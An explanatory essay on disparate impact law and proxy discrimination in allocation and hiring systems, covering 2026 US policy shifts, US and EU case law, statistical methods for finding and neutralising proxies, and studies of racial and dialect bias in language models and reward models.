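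The opinion from the Office of Legal Counsel, dated 9 June 2026, addressed the EEOC's employment guidelines and called them unconstitutional. In its view, the doctrine should catch only practices that are probably intentional discrimination in disguise. It would make three changes:

- An employer would have to show only that a practice is "rational, convenient, or helpful" for a valid business purpose.
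- A claimant would have to show that the practice itself caused the disparity, and not outside factors or the employer's other practices.
- A claimant would have to produce evidence of an alternative that works equally well.

This reading is hard to reconcile with *Griggs*. The Office of Legal Counsel's opinion lists high school graduation requirements among those that courts should presume to be job-related, although *Griggs* struck one down. Most of the racial gap in diplomas also came from outside Duke Power, in a state with segregated schools. The Office replies that there was a serious risk of intentional discrimination in the case, given the company's segregated jobs and when it introduced the tests. That is a fair point about Duke Power, but the Court decided the case on the assumption that the company did not intend to discriminate.

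In August, the Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, announced that it would stop bringing disparate impact claims. *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and “Unfair Discrimination” Claims* argues that neither the agency's general powers nor the Equal Credit Opportunity Act ever authorised such claims. It also lists the four-fifths rule among "suspect methodologies".

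*EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance* (Colvin, 2026) reports that the EEOC voted in October to rescind its 2012 guidance on job applicants' criminal records. The agency also plans to withdraw interpretive parts of the Uniform Guidelines, including the framework for showing that a test is job-related. According to the law firm Ogletree, the agency's agenda projected a final rule in November 2026, to take effect in January 2027. A reviewer should check the rule's current status before relying on the guidelines.

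None of this repeals a statute, and neither an agency nor the president can do so, as American Banker's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* points out. The National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) says the June opinion leaves private lawsuits and state-law claims in place. Courts may find the opinion's arguments persuasive but don't have to follow them.

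| Who might bring a claim | Position at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|
| Federal agencies | Have largely stopped, under the 2025 order |
| Job applicants and employees, under Title VII | Can still sue |
| Older workers, under the age discrimination statute | Can still sue; the June opinion does not cover age |
| Tenants and housing applicants, under the Fair Housing Act | Can still sue |
| Patients and pupils complaining of race discrimination under Title VI | Cannot sue for disparate impact, and agencies no longer act for them |
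| State agencies and claimants under state law | Depends on the state |

The withdrawal matters most under Title VI, because only federal agencies could enforce the doctrine there. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) describes the June opinion as complicating employers' decisions about whether to keep testing for unintentional bias. Stopping would be risky, since private claimants can still do their own calculations and a later administration can reverse the policy.

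### School poverty in Montgomery County

On 19 October 2026, the Supreme Court agreed to hear a case about whether a neutral attribute can conceal a racial purpose. The case concerns four selective middle school programmes in Montgomery County, Maryland. From 2017, the county compared pupils' test scores with those of pupils at schools with similar levels of poverty. It later replaced the competitive process with a lottery, but still used the comparison to decide who could enter.

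The parents who sued say the county chose school poverty as a criterion in order to admit fewer Asian American pupils, many of whom attend schools in richer areas. Their lawyers, Roper, Kieser and colleagues (2026), report in *Petition for Writ of Certiorari* that pupils at the lowest-poverty schools needed a score at the district's 93rd percentile to enter the maths and science lottery, while pupils at the highest-poverty schools needed only the 60th. At one programme, the Asian American share of invitations had already fallen from 45.6% in the three years before the 2017 change to 31.5% in the three years after it.

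In *Brief in Opposition*, the county's lawyers, Barley, Sagar and McKay (2026), reply that the county adopted the lottery because the pandemic had made the usual in-person exam impossible. Poverty affects who enters the draw, but chance then decides who gets a place. They add that the trial judge found nothing in the complaint to suggest that the county had introduced the lottery to change the schools' racial make-up.

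This is a claim of intentional discrimination under the Constitution, not a disparate impact claim. The lower courts dismissed it because Asian American pupils still won a share of places at least equal to their share of applicants. The Supreme Court will decide whether parents must show such a shortfall before a court may consider evidence of intent. ABC News' *Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions* (2026) quotes the parents' objection that, under that requirement, the government could "set specific racial targets, hit them" and avoid any inquiry.

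The choice of comparison could also matter for attribute lists. Suppose a group makes up half of a city's housing applicants, and a new list reduces its share of flats from 60% to 52%. The group's share of flats is still larger than its share of applicants, but it gets about 13% fewer flats than under the old list. A team that revises a list should report both comparisons, because the Court may soon change which one matters.

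The case also matters for designers who add an attribute such as neighbourhood deprivation. Someone who did well at a poor school may have overcome more than someone with the same score from a rich one, and that is a reason to count school poverty regardless of race. If a team adds school poverty because it correlates with race, the parents' argument would apply. Law360's *Justices Poised To Scrutinize Bias Test Disfavored By Trump* suggests that the ruling could also affect employment law.

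### Illinois and Europe

In May 2024, before the federal withdrawal began, Illinois legislators passed a law on AI in employment, effective from 1 January 2026. According to LegiScan's *IL HB3773* (2024), its two main prohibitions bar employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating against a protected class and from using postcodes "as a proxy" for one. The first prohibition covers results without mentioning intent, and the second is unusual because it names a particular attribute.

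The scope of the postcode rule is unclear. An employer might use postcodes to estimate commuting time, not race. This would not count as using them as a proxy for race under a test based on intention, but it might under one based on correlation or past segregation. The safest course is to leave postcodes off a hiring list in Illinois and ask about commuting directly if it matters. That would avoid the postcode rule, though the ban on discriminatory effects would still apply. The law covers only employment, so it would not apply to a hospital's kidney list.

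The EU's Race Equality Directive of 2000 covers health care and housing as well as work, so a European patient could challenge a kidney list that a US patient could not. Under the directive, indirect discrimination occurs when a neutral rule puts people of one racial or ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule has a legitimate aim and the means of achieving it are appropriate and necessary.

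In *CHEZ* (2015), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered a practice that differed by district. A Bulgarian electricity company put its meters six or seven metres high in a mainly Roma neighbourhood, where customers could not read them. Elsewhere it put them at about eye level or lower. The company said that people in the neighbourhood had tampered with meters. The court accepted that preventing theft was a legitimate aim, but told the Bulgarian court to consider whether the company had a less harmful way to do it. Even if it had none, the practice would fail if the disadvantage to residents was out of proportion to the aim. This last requirement goes beyond the American test, under which a justified practice normally survives if no adequate alternative exists.

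European claimants may also have less to prove about causes. In *Essop v Home Office* (2017), ethnic minority candidates for promotion in the British civil service passed a test at 40.3% of the white candidates' rate, and nobody knew why. The UK Supreme Court held that the claimants had to show that the test put their group at a disadvantage and that they had suffered that disadvantage themselves, but did not have to explain why the group did worse.

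The nearest European authority on public preferences is *WABE* (2021), a case about employees of a nursery and a chemist's shop who wore headscarves. The Court of Justice said that an employer who bans visible religious symbols must show a genuine need for the rule, and that the "legitimate wishes" of customers or users can help to show it. For example, parents might want their children's carers not to display any religion. But the court distinguished such wishes from customers' discriminatory demands, which cannot justify a rule. A European city could therefore cite its survey as evidence if it could show that the weight on residence did not come from residents' views about race.

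### Whether the doctrine is a good one

Critics have a strong argument that disparate impact law is too broad. The FTC quotes the law professor Gail Heriot, who offered to give $10,000 to charity if anyone could name a job qualification that had mattered in a real case and had no disparate impact on any group, and who has not had to pay. Almost any attribute list would also have a disparate impact on some group, because age, income, health and family size all vary between groups. Enforcers can then choose whom to pursue, and an organisation can't know in advance whether its list is safe.

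Burrows (2026), in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, replies that only unjustified disparities are unlawful. Burrows, who chaired the EEOC from 2021 to 2025, describes a trucking company that rejected female drivers because of a test, although it had no evidence that the test was related to the job and many of the women had already done such work successfully. This reply is convincing if courts set a sensible standard of justification. If the standard is very strict, Heriot's worry still applies. Under the Office of Legal Counsel's standard, the trucking company might have won by showing that its test was plausibly helpful.

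Critics also fear quotas. An employer worried about lawsuits may quietly adjust its hiring until the numbers match, which would discriminate against individuals. Justice Antonin Scalia warned in *Ricci* that the doctrine puts "a racial thumb on the scales". *Teal* partly answers this concern, since a balanced total does not excuse an unfair step in the selection process. But employers still have a reason to balance their totals, because doing so makes people less likely to sue.

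Justice Clarence Thomas objected in *Inclusive Communities* that a disparity at an institution may reflect inequalities outside it. This is often true, and it would be wrong to accuse a city of racism because its applicants started out unequal. But that does not entitle the city to use an attribute that serves no good purpose and makes those inequalities worse. Duke Power had not created North Carolina's segregated schools, but its diploma rule further disadvantaged the Black workers who had attended them.

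The FTC thinks that claims of intentional discrimination are enough, because judges have long experience of detecting false excuses. This approach works best when one person made the decision and left a record of the reasons. In value elicitation, thousands of anonymous respondents may each have let race affect a few choices, and an unprejudiced designer may then have fitted the weights, so there may be no false excuse to detect. When a designer presents an attribute as a measure of something, such as residence as a measure of caring, disparate impact doctrine offers a way to check that claim without having to identify anyone who discriminated intentionally.

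Disparate impact law works less well for priorities that a city openly defends as moral ones. If residents debate whether parents should come before people without children and decide that they should, no evidence about performance can show that the residents were right. A judge who applied a strict standard of necessity would be replacing the public's moral view with another one. Courts therefore have good reason to leave some room for elicited priorities, as long as the city has a reason for each attribute that it would be willing to give to the people who lose out.

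## Finding the proxies and choosing a remedy

In the housing example, which had only three attributes, removing length of residence nearly closed the gap between the two groups. A longer list is harder to check because several attributes may each carry a little information about race or sex. A designer can look for proxies by trying to predict the protected attribute from the permitted ones, and by refitting the model with the protected attribute included. The designer then has to decide separately what to do about any proxy, and the possible remedies lead to quite different results.

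### Predicting the protected attribute

Deleting a column from a dataset often removes little information. In *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (2016), Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst discuss redundant encoding, which occurs when other data reveal who belongs to a protected group. Hospital records with no column for sex may still include first names, heights and visits to a maternity ward. Barocas and Selbst point out that this is hard to fix because the attributes that reveal group membership may also be relevant to the decision.

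To measure redundant encoding, a designer trains a second model to predict the protected attribute from everything on the list, then tests it on people left out of its training data. The usual score is the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that the model, given one random person from each group, correctly identifies which is in which group, counting ties as half. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. In the earlier example, 70% of group 1 and 30% of group 0 had professional jobs, so job alone has an AUC of 0.70.

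Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, label bias, and proxies*, calculated this score for datasets that fairness researchers often use:

| Dataset | Protected attribute | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | Sex | 0.998 |
| Crime rates in US communities | Ethnicity | 0.98 |
| Adult (incomes from the US census) | Sex | 0.93 |
| Photographs of skin conditions | Skin type | 0.89 |
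| German credit applications | Age | 0.79 |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | Ethnicity | 0.69 |
| Folktables (employment from US census surveys) | Ethnicity | 0.68 |

The Adult data score so highly for sex because their "relationship" column includes the values "husband" and "wife".

The designer should test each attribute alone and then all of them together. *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions* (Sonna and Grastien, 2025) gives a formal definition that covers attributes that reveal sex only in combination. In its analysis of the German credit data, every unmarried applicant who wanted a car loan was a man. This pattern may be a quirk of a dataset with only 1,000 applicants, but a model can still learn it.

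An average score such as the AUC can also miss an attribute that reveals group membership for only a few people. Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, proposes a test for this. The analyst divides an attribute's values into regions, such as ten equal bands of waiting time, and finds the region where the protected group's share is highest. Sharma calls this share the attribute's proxy capacity. The attribute fails if its proxy capacity reaches a threshold $T$, which depends on the group's share of the population, $\pi$:

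$$T = \frac{B\pi}{1-\pi+B\pi}$$

The analyst chooses the Bayes factor $B$, which is the probability that a member of the group falls in that region divided by the probability that a non-member does. With $B$ set at 19, the threshold is 95% for a group that makes up half the population, 83% for one that makes up a fifth, and 37% for one that makes up 3%. A fixed threshold of 95% would be much harder to reach for small groups, requiring a Bayes factor of about 614 for the 3% group.

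In one of Sharma's simulations, a group made up 20% of the population but 86% of the people in one region. The region attribute's correlation with group membership was only 0.02, and its AUC was 0.52. In the Adult data, the test picked out China, India and Vietnam as countries of origin that reveal Asian or Pacific Islander race. A common measure of average association ranked the United States above all three.

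Sharma works for the lender Upstart, which funded the research and has applied for patents on some of the methods. The test also has a serious limit for value elicitation, because the measured weight on an attribute can include a preference about group even when the attribute doesn't reliably identify people's group. In the two-group example, professionals are 70% group 1, compared with 50% of the population, which is a Bayes factor of 2.3. Job would pass with a threshold of 19, and even with 3, the lowest Sharma uses. Yet about 24% of the measured weight on job came from a preference for group 1.

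Hospital records also cannot reveal respondents' stereotypes, so a designer should run the prediction on respondents' guesses as well.

### Refitting the model and watching the weights

Fitting the model with and without the protected attribute shows whether another attribute's weight partly reflects a preference about the protected one. In the example, the weight on job falls from 1.32 to 1.00 when group is included.

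Huang and Hooker flag an attribute if the shift is statistically significant and exceeds 10% of the original weight. They tried this on the prices that 34 Illinois car insurers quoted for the same driver, a 30-year-old schoolteacher, in 923 postcodes. In 104 of these postcodes, most residents were not white. The suspected proxy was an official measure of claims costs in each area.

With the usual formula for statistical uncertainty, none of the 34 shifts was significant. That formula assumes the two fits use separate data, but both use the same prices, so much of their error cancels when the analyst subtracts one weight from the other. Correcting for this reduced the uncertainty by 92% on average and made all 34 shifts significant. Sixteen exceeded the 10% threshold, and the largest was 22.2%. These results concern neighbourhoods, not individual customers, and the analysis controlled only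 for claims costs and whether the postcode was in Chicago, so they are better evidence that the usual formula is wrong than that any particular insurer discriminates.

A designer who fits both models to the same choices has a similar problem. One solution is to draw many random samples of respondents, refit both models to each sample, and see how much the difference between the weights varies. This isn't necessary for the survey experiment that hides group from some respondents and shows it to others, because different people answer each version.

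The analyst also has to refit the model to the original choices, not to the scores it produces. The finished model in the example gives every professional 1.32 points. A reviewer who fitted those scores using job and group would get a weight of 1.32 on job and 0 on group, so the model would appear to have no problem. An organisation that wants outside reviewers to find proxies must therefore let them see the original choices.

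### Why correlation is not enough

If people have no preference about a protected attribute, a correlated attribute absorbs nothing from it, however strong the correlation. Suppose black patients have waited longer on average, and respondents care about waiting but not about race. The weight on waiting time is then the same whether or not the model includes race. *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing* (2022) gives an insurance example in which the permitted attributes correlate with the protected one but fully explain the claims. The price that ignores the protected attribute is then the same as the price that uses it.

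*Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models* (2018) counts part of a model as a proxy only if it correlates closely with the protected attribute and also influences the model's output. This rightly excludes correlated attributes that don't affect the output. But waiting time could meet both conditions even if respondents had no preference about race, so the method lets the analyst exempt one attribute whose use is justified. *Proxy Non-Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (2017) likewise relies on moral judgement to decide which of the detected proxies need repair.

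A strong link still matters, because it makes a model more vulnerable to prejudice in the data. Ceccon and colleagues tested this by relabelling every high-earning woman in the Adult training data as a low earner. The resulting model recognised high-earning women much less often than high-earning men, and the gap rose from 8 to 55 percentage points. A similar change to the Folktables data, where the other columns reveal little about ethnicity, raised the corresponding gap only from 5 to 9 points. When they removed the strongest proxies one by one, the corrupted labels did less damage.

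Prejudiced survey answers resemble those corrupted labels, so a list that lets respondents guess a patient's group accurately carries a similar risk.

### Dropping or altering the attribute

The simplest remedy is to remove the proxy from the list, refit the whole model and repeat the tests. Refitting is necessary because the remaining attributes may come to reflect the same preference. For example, if a list for kidney allocation includes both district and job, respondents who no longer see a patient's district may rely more on the patient's job to guess race.

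Dropping one of several proxies can increase discrimination. In a simulation from *Repairing without Retraining* (2019), two attributes together acted as a proxy for a group. Removing one and refitting the model raised the measured discrimination from 14.0% to 24.8%.

Dropping an attribute works best when there is no good reason to use it, as with a patient's district when travel time does not affect the transplant. It is a poor choice for waiting time, which is also a fair reason for priority.

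Sharma suggests altering the attribute instead. A lender might stop counting credit history beyond a certain length, so that a very long history no longer reveals that an applicant is old. Sharma also describes an automated version, in which a program learns to use a person's other attributes to calculate a correction that makes the proxy less revealing. The program doesn't need data on anyone's group once the system is running.

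In census data on Californians' incomes, 29% of people without a high school diploma belonged to the category "some other race", compared with 12% of people overall. Removing education lowered the AUC for predicting who earned more than $50,000 from 0.896 to 0.887. Three versions of the correction lowered the most revealing share from 29% to between 14% and 24%, and kept between 51% and 89% of education's contribution to accuracy.

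A hospital could explain a cap on waiting time to a patient much more easily than it could explain why the patient's recorded wait had changed because of apparently unrelated facts. The method also aims to preserve accuracy, which in value elicitation means predicting people's choices, including their prejudiced ones. As Sharma acknowledges, it corrects one attribute at a time, so several corrected attributes together may still reveal someone's group.

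### Replacing it with a more direct measure

Job might be standing in for something the hospital could assess directly, such as whether patients take their medicine reliably. To replace it, the designer would:

1. Ask respondents why the attribute matters to them.
2. Find a measure of that reason.
3. Show both facts in a new survey, varying them independently, and see whether the old attribute's weight falls to about zero.
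4. Check that the new measure is equally accurate for each protected group.

Designers can easily overlook the last step. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues studied a commercial program that US hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. The program did not use race. The hospitals wanted to find the patients with the greatest needs, but the program predicted how much each patient's care would cost. Hospitals had spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so the program underestimated Black patients' needs.

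At the score that led to automatic enrolment, Black patients had about 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing this disparity would have raised the share of automatically enrolled patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%. They then worked with the manufacturer on a version that predicted a combination of health and cost. Without giving anyone points for race, this version reduced the excess illness among Black patients, compared with white patients with the same score, by 84%.

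During the COVID-19 pandemic, many US states and hospitals wrote triage rules for who would get a ventilator if there were too few. The rules typically left out race and counted the SOFA score, which measures how badly a patient's organs are failing. Many also counted other serious illnesses. Both factors seem relevant to survival, but Black patients have higher rates of some long-term illnesses, including kidney disease, which can also raise the SOFA score.

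Elisabeth Riviello and colleagues (2022) applied Massachusetts's scoring system to the records of 498 intensive care patients at six hospitals in the Boston area. The system would have put 15% of Black patients in the lowest priority group, compared with 8% of all other patients. Hayley Gershengorn and colleagues (2021) found no such racial difference at two hospitals in Miami, so the disparity seems to depend on the scoring rules and the patients.

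Deepshikha Ashana and colleagues (2021) found that SOFA overestimated Black patients' risk of dying, which makes an unequal result harder to defend. A hospital that used SOFA would have ranked some Black patients too low even by its own aim of saving the most lives. Designers of attribute lists should test medical measures by group before treating them as neutral replacements for social ones.

### Neutralising

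Some proxies have a good justification that no other measure captures. Neutralising aims to keep an attribute's own weight and remove whatever it absorbed from the protected one. Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, proposed it as an alternative to banning contentious attributes, and found that it kept more of a model's accuracy. IZA World of Labor (2021) describes the procedure in plain terms: the model includes the contentious attributes at first, then replaces everyone's values with the population average. In the two-group example, the designer would:

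1. Fit the model with both job and group, which gives weights of 1.0 and 0.8.
2. Give every patient the average value for group, which is 0.5 because the groups are the same size.
3. Rank patients by the resulting scores.

Every patient now gets 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 points for group, so professionals score 1.4 and everyone else scores 0.4. The shared 0.4 doesn't affect the ranking, so in a weighted sum, neutralising has the same effect as using the job weight of 1.0 from the full model instead of 1.32. The ranking software doesn't need data on which group a patient belongs to.

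For models that are not weighted sums, Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022), in *Discrimination-free insurance pricing*, give a general formula. Let $\mu(x,a)$ be the model's prediction for someone with permitted attributes $x$ and protected attribute $a$. Hiding the protected attribute and neutralising it both average these predictions, but they use different proportions:

$$\text{hidden}(x) = \sum_a \mu(x,a)\,P(a \mid x) \qquad \text{neutralised}(x) = \sum_a \mu(x,a)\,P(a)$$

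The hidden version uses $P(a \mid x)$, each group's share of the people with attributes $x$, which amounts to inferring someone's group from those attributes. The neutralised version uses $P(a)$, each group's share of the whole population, which is the same for everyone.

Lindholm and colleagues illustrate this with invented health insurance data in which 85% of smokers are women, compared with 45% of all customers. Female smokers average 0.241 claims each and male smokers average 0.167. If the insurer ignores sex, it predicts 0.229 claims for any smoker, which is close to the women's figure because most smokers are women. Neutralising lowers the prediction to 0.200. Women pay 53.6% of the total cost when the insurer openly prices by sex, 47.8% when it ignores sex and 45.7% when it neutralises.

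In this example, neutralised prices would cover only 110.77 of the 112 claims customers made. An insurer has to correct for this shortfall, but a hospital that only ranks patients doesn't, because adding the same amount to every score leaves the order unchanged.

The method fails when the data contain no people with a certain combination of attributes. Lindholm and colleagues give the example of a girls' college. No man has attended one, so no data can show how the model should treat a man who did. A survey can sometimes solve this by asking about invented people with the missing combination, though respondents may not take a question about a male graduate of a girls' college seriously.

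The designer may also have to choose which population to average over. If a professional job is worth 1.2 points for patients in group 1 but 0.8 for patients in group 0, its neutralised weight is 1.0 when the groups are the same size. If group 1 is only 10% of the population, the weight is 0.84. Averaging is not the only approach. *Discrimination-insensitive pricing* (2026) presents a variant in which the riskiest customers pay more than the price openly fitted to the higher-risk sex.

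Neutralising can also increase the difference between groups. If respondents prefer group 0, neutralising raises the weight on job from 0.68 to 1.0, and the average gap in favour of group 1 grows from 0.27 to 0.40. Lindholm and colleagues note the same possibility in insurance.

Before neutralising, a designer should check whether it would change any decisions. Under the earlier invented assumptions about sex, neutralising would shrink the kidney survey's weight on heavy drinking from −2.03 to −1.44, because guesses accounted for the other 0.59. The eight kinds of patient in the survey would stay in the same order, so a hospital that used only the ranking would make the same choices. The difference could matter once the list included more attributes.

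### Comparing the results

Suppose 2,000 patients, half from each group, need one of 750 kidneys. As before, 70% of group 1 and 30% of group 0 have professional jobs. Half the patients have waited a long time, regardless of group or job, and a long wait has a weight of 1.2. The hospital follows the ranking and chooses at random among tied patients.

| Treatment of group and job | Average score gap | Kidneys for group 1 | Kidneys for group 0 | Ratio of selection rates |
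|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group weighed openly | 1.20 | 600 | 150 | 0.25 |
| Group hidden | 0.528 | 525 | 225 | 0.43 |
| Group neutralised | 0.40 | 425 | 325 | 0.76 |
| Group hidden and job dropped | 0 | 375 | 375 | 1.00 |

Neutralising moves 100 kidneys from group 1 to group 0, because patients who have waited a long time without a professional job now rank above professionals with shorter waits. It removes the preference for group 1 that the job weight had absorbed. The result is still unequal and would still fail the four-fifths check, because professional jobs still raise a patient's rank and more people in group 1 have them.

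The remaining gap is acceptable only if having a professional job is a good reason to give someone a kidney. It probably isn't, so the hospital should probably drop that attribute, however carefully an analyst has adjusted its weight. If the attribute were years on dialysis, neutralising it would be the better remedy, because dropping it just to equalise the totals would be unfair to the patients who had waited longest.

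*What is fair?* (Lindholm, Richman and colleagues, 2024) shows that this conflict is general. Prices can be free of proxy discrimination and still differ between groups on average, or have the same distribution in each group and still involve proxy discrimination. A team that tests for only one of these properties learns little about the other.

### Constraining the outcome

A designer who wants a particular result can impose it directly, for instance by requiring a ratio of at least 0.80 and finding the ranking that meets it with the least change. Starting from the neutralised ranking, the hospital would need to move only nine more kidneys, which would bring the totals to 416 for group 1 and 334 for group 0.

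In the neutralised ranking, the last 250 kidneys go at random to patients who have waited a long time but do not have professional jobs, each of whom has a 50% chance. To reach the target by moving those nine kidneys between tied patients, the hospital would have to lower the chance to 44% for patients in group 1 and raise it to about 53% for those in group 0. Patients with identical listed attributes would then have different chances because of their group, which in the United States would risk a disparate treatment claim.

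Lindholm and colleagues raise a similar objection to methods that equalise insurance prices by adjusting the data or the final prices. The adjustments explicitly depend on customers' protected attributes, so it is unclear whether the insurer has avoided even direct discrimination. They also depend on the insurer's mix of customers, so they would differ between companies. Likewise, two hospitals with the same moral priorities could treat the same patient differently because their patient populations differ.

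The hospital could instead constrain the weights, which would apply equally to everyone. That doesn't help in this example, because any job weight above 0 and below 1.2 produces the same ranking. With a longer list, a designer can usually do more to reduce a gap without using group membership, though the intention behind the change may still matter legally.

### Collecting the data that testing requires

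Most of these tests need data on the attribute that the designer left out. Lindholm and colleagues conclude that neutralising generally requires insurers to collect customers' protected attributes, which raises privacy concerns. Prince and Schwarcz's proposed remedies for proxy discrimination include mandatory collection and disclosure of such data.

Value elicitation has an advantage here because the people in the survey are invented. A designer can give them any race or sex, measure how these affect respondents' choices and neutralise the effect without recording a real patient's race. The hospital needs real patients' data only to check which of their attributes predict race and who would get the kidneys.

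Organisations without such data often guess. US lenders estimate applicants' race from their surnames and addresses, but *Fair Learning with Private Demographic Data* (2020) warns that such guesses can bias estimates of discrimination. Sharma gives an example in which the estimated probability of membership is 0.9 for every member of a group and 0.1 for everyone else. A region that is 95% group members then appears to be only 86%, and could wrongly pass the test. The method is especially unreliable for testing postcodes, because the guess about race already uses people's addresses.

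Another option is to collect deliberately unreliable answers. A device could record each patient's true group 80% of the time and the other group 20% of the time, so that nobody can learn much from a single record. If 70% of professionals and 30% of other patients belong to group 1, the records will show about 62% and 38%. The analyst knows the error rate and can recover the true difference: (0.62 − 0.38)/0.6 = 0.4. *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025) studies neutralising when insurers hold protected attributes in privatised form. The added errors make estimates less precise, so a small hospital might have too few patients.

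European law restricts the collection of some of these data. The General Data Protection Regulation gives extra protection to "special categories", which include ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation but not sex or age. The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires providers of high-risk systems to look for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination. These systems include those public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential services such as health care. Ceccon and colleagues point out that the rules do not specify how to look for these biases.

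Article 10(5) of the Act makes an exception that lets providers use special categories of data to detect and correct bias in high-risk systems. They may do this only when it is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would be inadequate. They must limit access to the data, protect people's identities, not share the data with other organisations, and record why they needed it. They must delete the data once they have corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.

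Under the Act as adopted, this exception was due to apply from 2 August 2026, along with most of the rules for high-risk systems. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing many of those rules, in some cases until December 2027, and extending the exception to other AI systems and to the organisations that use them. A European hospital should check the current text before collecting patients' ethnicity for this purpose. Even under the exception, it would still need a lawful basis under the General Data Protection Regulation.

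## Handling language models, which have no written attribute list

Dropping, replacing or neutralising an attribute means changing an entry on a list, but a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, has no such list. If a hospital pastes two patients' notes into a chatbot and asks who should get the kidney, the model receives everything in the notes, including names, home towns, hobbies and turns of phrase. Any detail in the notes could affect its answer, whereas a fact the designer leaves off a written list has a weight of zero.

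### How models learn preferences from whole answers

Developers of language models also use pairwise comparisons, but their raters compare answers instead of people. A rater reads a question and two answers, then picks the better answer. The developer uses many such choices to train a reward model, a network that takes a question and an answer and produces a single score. Training usually relies on the same Bradley-Terry model as the kidney survey, but the network computes the score from all the words instead of from a weighted sum of listed attributes, so no single number in it is the weight on age or race. The developer then adjusts the language model so that its answers get higher scores.

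A rater may prefer an answer because it is accurate or polite, or because it sounds like the way the rater talks, but the choice doesn't show which. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) adds that outsiders know little about who the raters are for most datasets of such choices. A model can also pick up prejudices before any rater is involved, from the web pages it learns from.

Ordinary details can act as proxies for attributes such as gender. In *Surprising gender biases in GPT*, Fulgu and Capraro (2024) gave three GPT models sentences written in the style of a schoolchild and asked them to imagine the writer. When the child's favourite toy was a doll, all three models identified the writer as a girl every time. When the child had a Superman figure, GPT-4 and GPT-4o always identified the writer as a boy. But all three usually identified the writer as a girl when the child's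 favourite colour was blue, so a designer cannot rely on human stereotypes alone to predict a model's inferences.

### Language models and the kidney questions

*Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) tested language models from 2024 and 2025 on questions that people had already answered, including the 28 comparisons from the kidney survey by Freedman and colleagues. The models' answers matched people's on the top two and bottom two kinds of patient, but many models gave drinking more weight than age, while people put age first.

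Some models also did not trade one attribute off against another. Two DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, and Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 always chose the lighter drinker. People were more willing to make trade-offs. The scores fitted to their choices imply that about 70% would choose a healthy 70-year-old who hardly drank over a 30-year-old heavy drinker with cancer in remission.

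The models disagreed about dependants, the attribute that separates Ruth from Daniel. When two patients differed only in this, most people chose the one with more dependants, while Claude 3.5 Haiku chose the one with fewer. GPT-4o made the same choice as most people on these questions, but not when the patients also differed in age and drinking. A hospital that switched models could therefore reverse the order of Ruth and Daniel without anyone deciding to.

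Another set of questions used cases on which people are divided. The models gave more weight than people did to expected years of life and to the hours a patient could work after the transplant, and less to waiting time. Their answers also understated how much people disagree. Across the 14 questions about age, drinking and dependants, 17% of people's answers went against the majority, compared with 0.2% to 6% of the models' answers, depending on the model. The models rarely chose a coin toss when it was an option.

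Dickerson and colleagues then trained four smaller models on 3,960 choices made by 132 people. The best model's accuracy in predicting new choices rose from 58% to 77%. A decision tree, which is a short series of yes-or-no questions about the listed attributes, reached 78% with the same data. For a decision that three attributes can describe, the language model was no more accurate than the decision tree, which has the advantage that a reviewer can read it.

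Newer models have replaced the ones in this study, so these priorities may have changed. The questions also described patients by a few listed attributes, so they could not show how a model would react to anything else in a patient's notes, such as the way the patient writes.

### Dialect

Linguists have long tested for prejudice by playing recordings in two dialects and asking listeners to judge the speakers. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues adapted this method to text in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024). They gave 12 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, tweets in African American English or Standard American English and asked about the people who wrote them. The prompts did not mention race. One tweet began "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its standard version began "I am so happy".

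In invented trials where the defendant's tweet was the only evidence, the models convicted 68.7% of speakers of African American English and 62.1% of speakers of Standard American English. When the defendant was guilty of murder, they chose death over life imprisonment 27.7% of the time for speakers of African American English and 22.8% for speakers of Standard American English. These figures combine results from tweets translated directly between the dialects with results from unrelated tweets in each, so differences in topic may explain part of the gap, although Hofmann and colleagues found similar results in both settings.

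They also compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had trained further on human feedback. The table shows how favourable each model's top adjectives were, from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive).

| What the model described | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| African Americans, named openly | −0.22 | 1.05 |
| Speakers of African American English, race not mentioned | −1.15 | −1.03 |

Feedback from raters greatly improved what the model wrote about African Americans when the question named them, but made no significant difference when only the dialect identified them. One would expect this if raters reject openly racist answers but seldom see a pair of answers that differ because of someone's dialect.

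Reward models' scores can also depend on dialect. Mire and colleagues tested 17 reward models on 1,843 questions, each with a better and a worse answer. After software had rewritten the text in African American English, the models picked the better answer less often, by 4 percentage points on average, and scored the rewritten answers lower than the originals. But the rewriting may have made the text unnatural. On pairs of texts written by people, six models scored the mainstream version higher, nine scored the African American English version higher, and two showed no significant difference.

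In *The Dialect Tax*, Yang (2026) found similarly mixed results in ten other reward models. Eight gave significantly different scores to the same problem and answer when the problem's dialect changed. On average they favoured Standard American English for problems about algorithms and African American English for logic and planning, but all of these effects were small. The difference in accuracy was more consistent, since every family of language models Yang tested, including GPT-5.5, reasoned less accurately when a question was in African American English.

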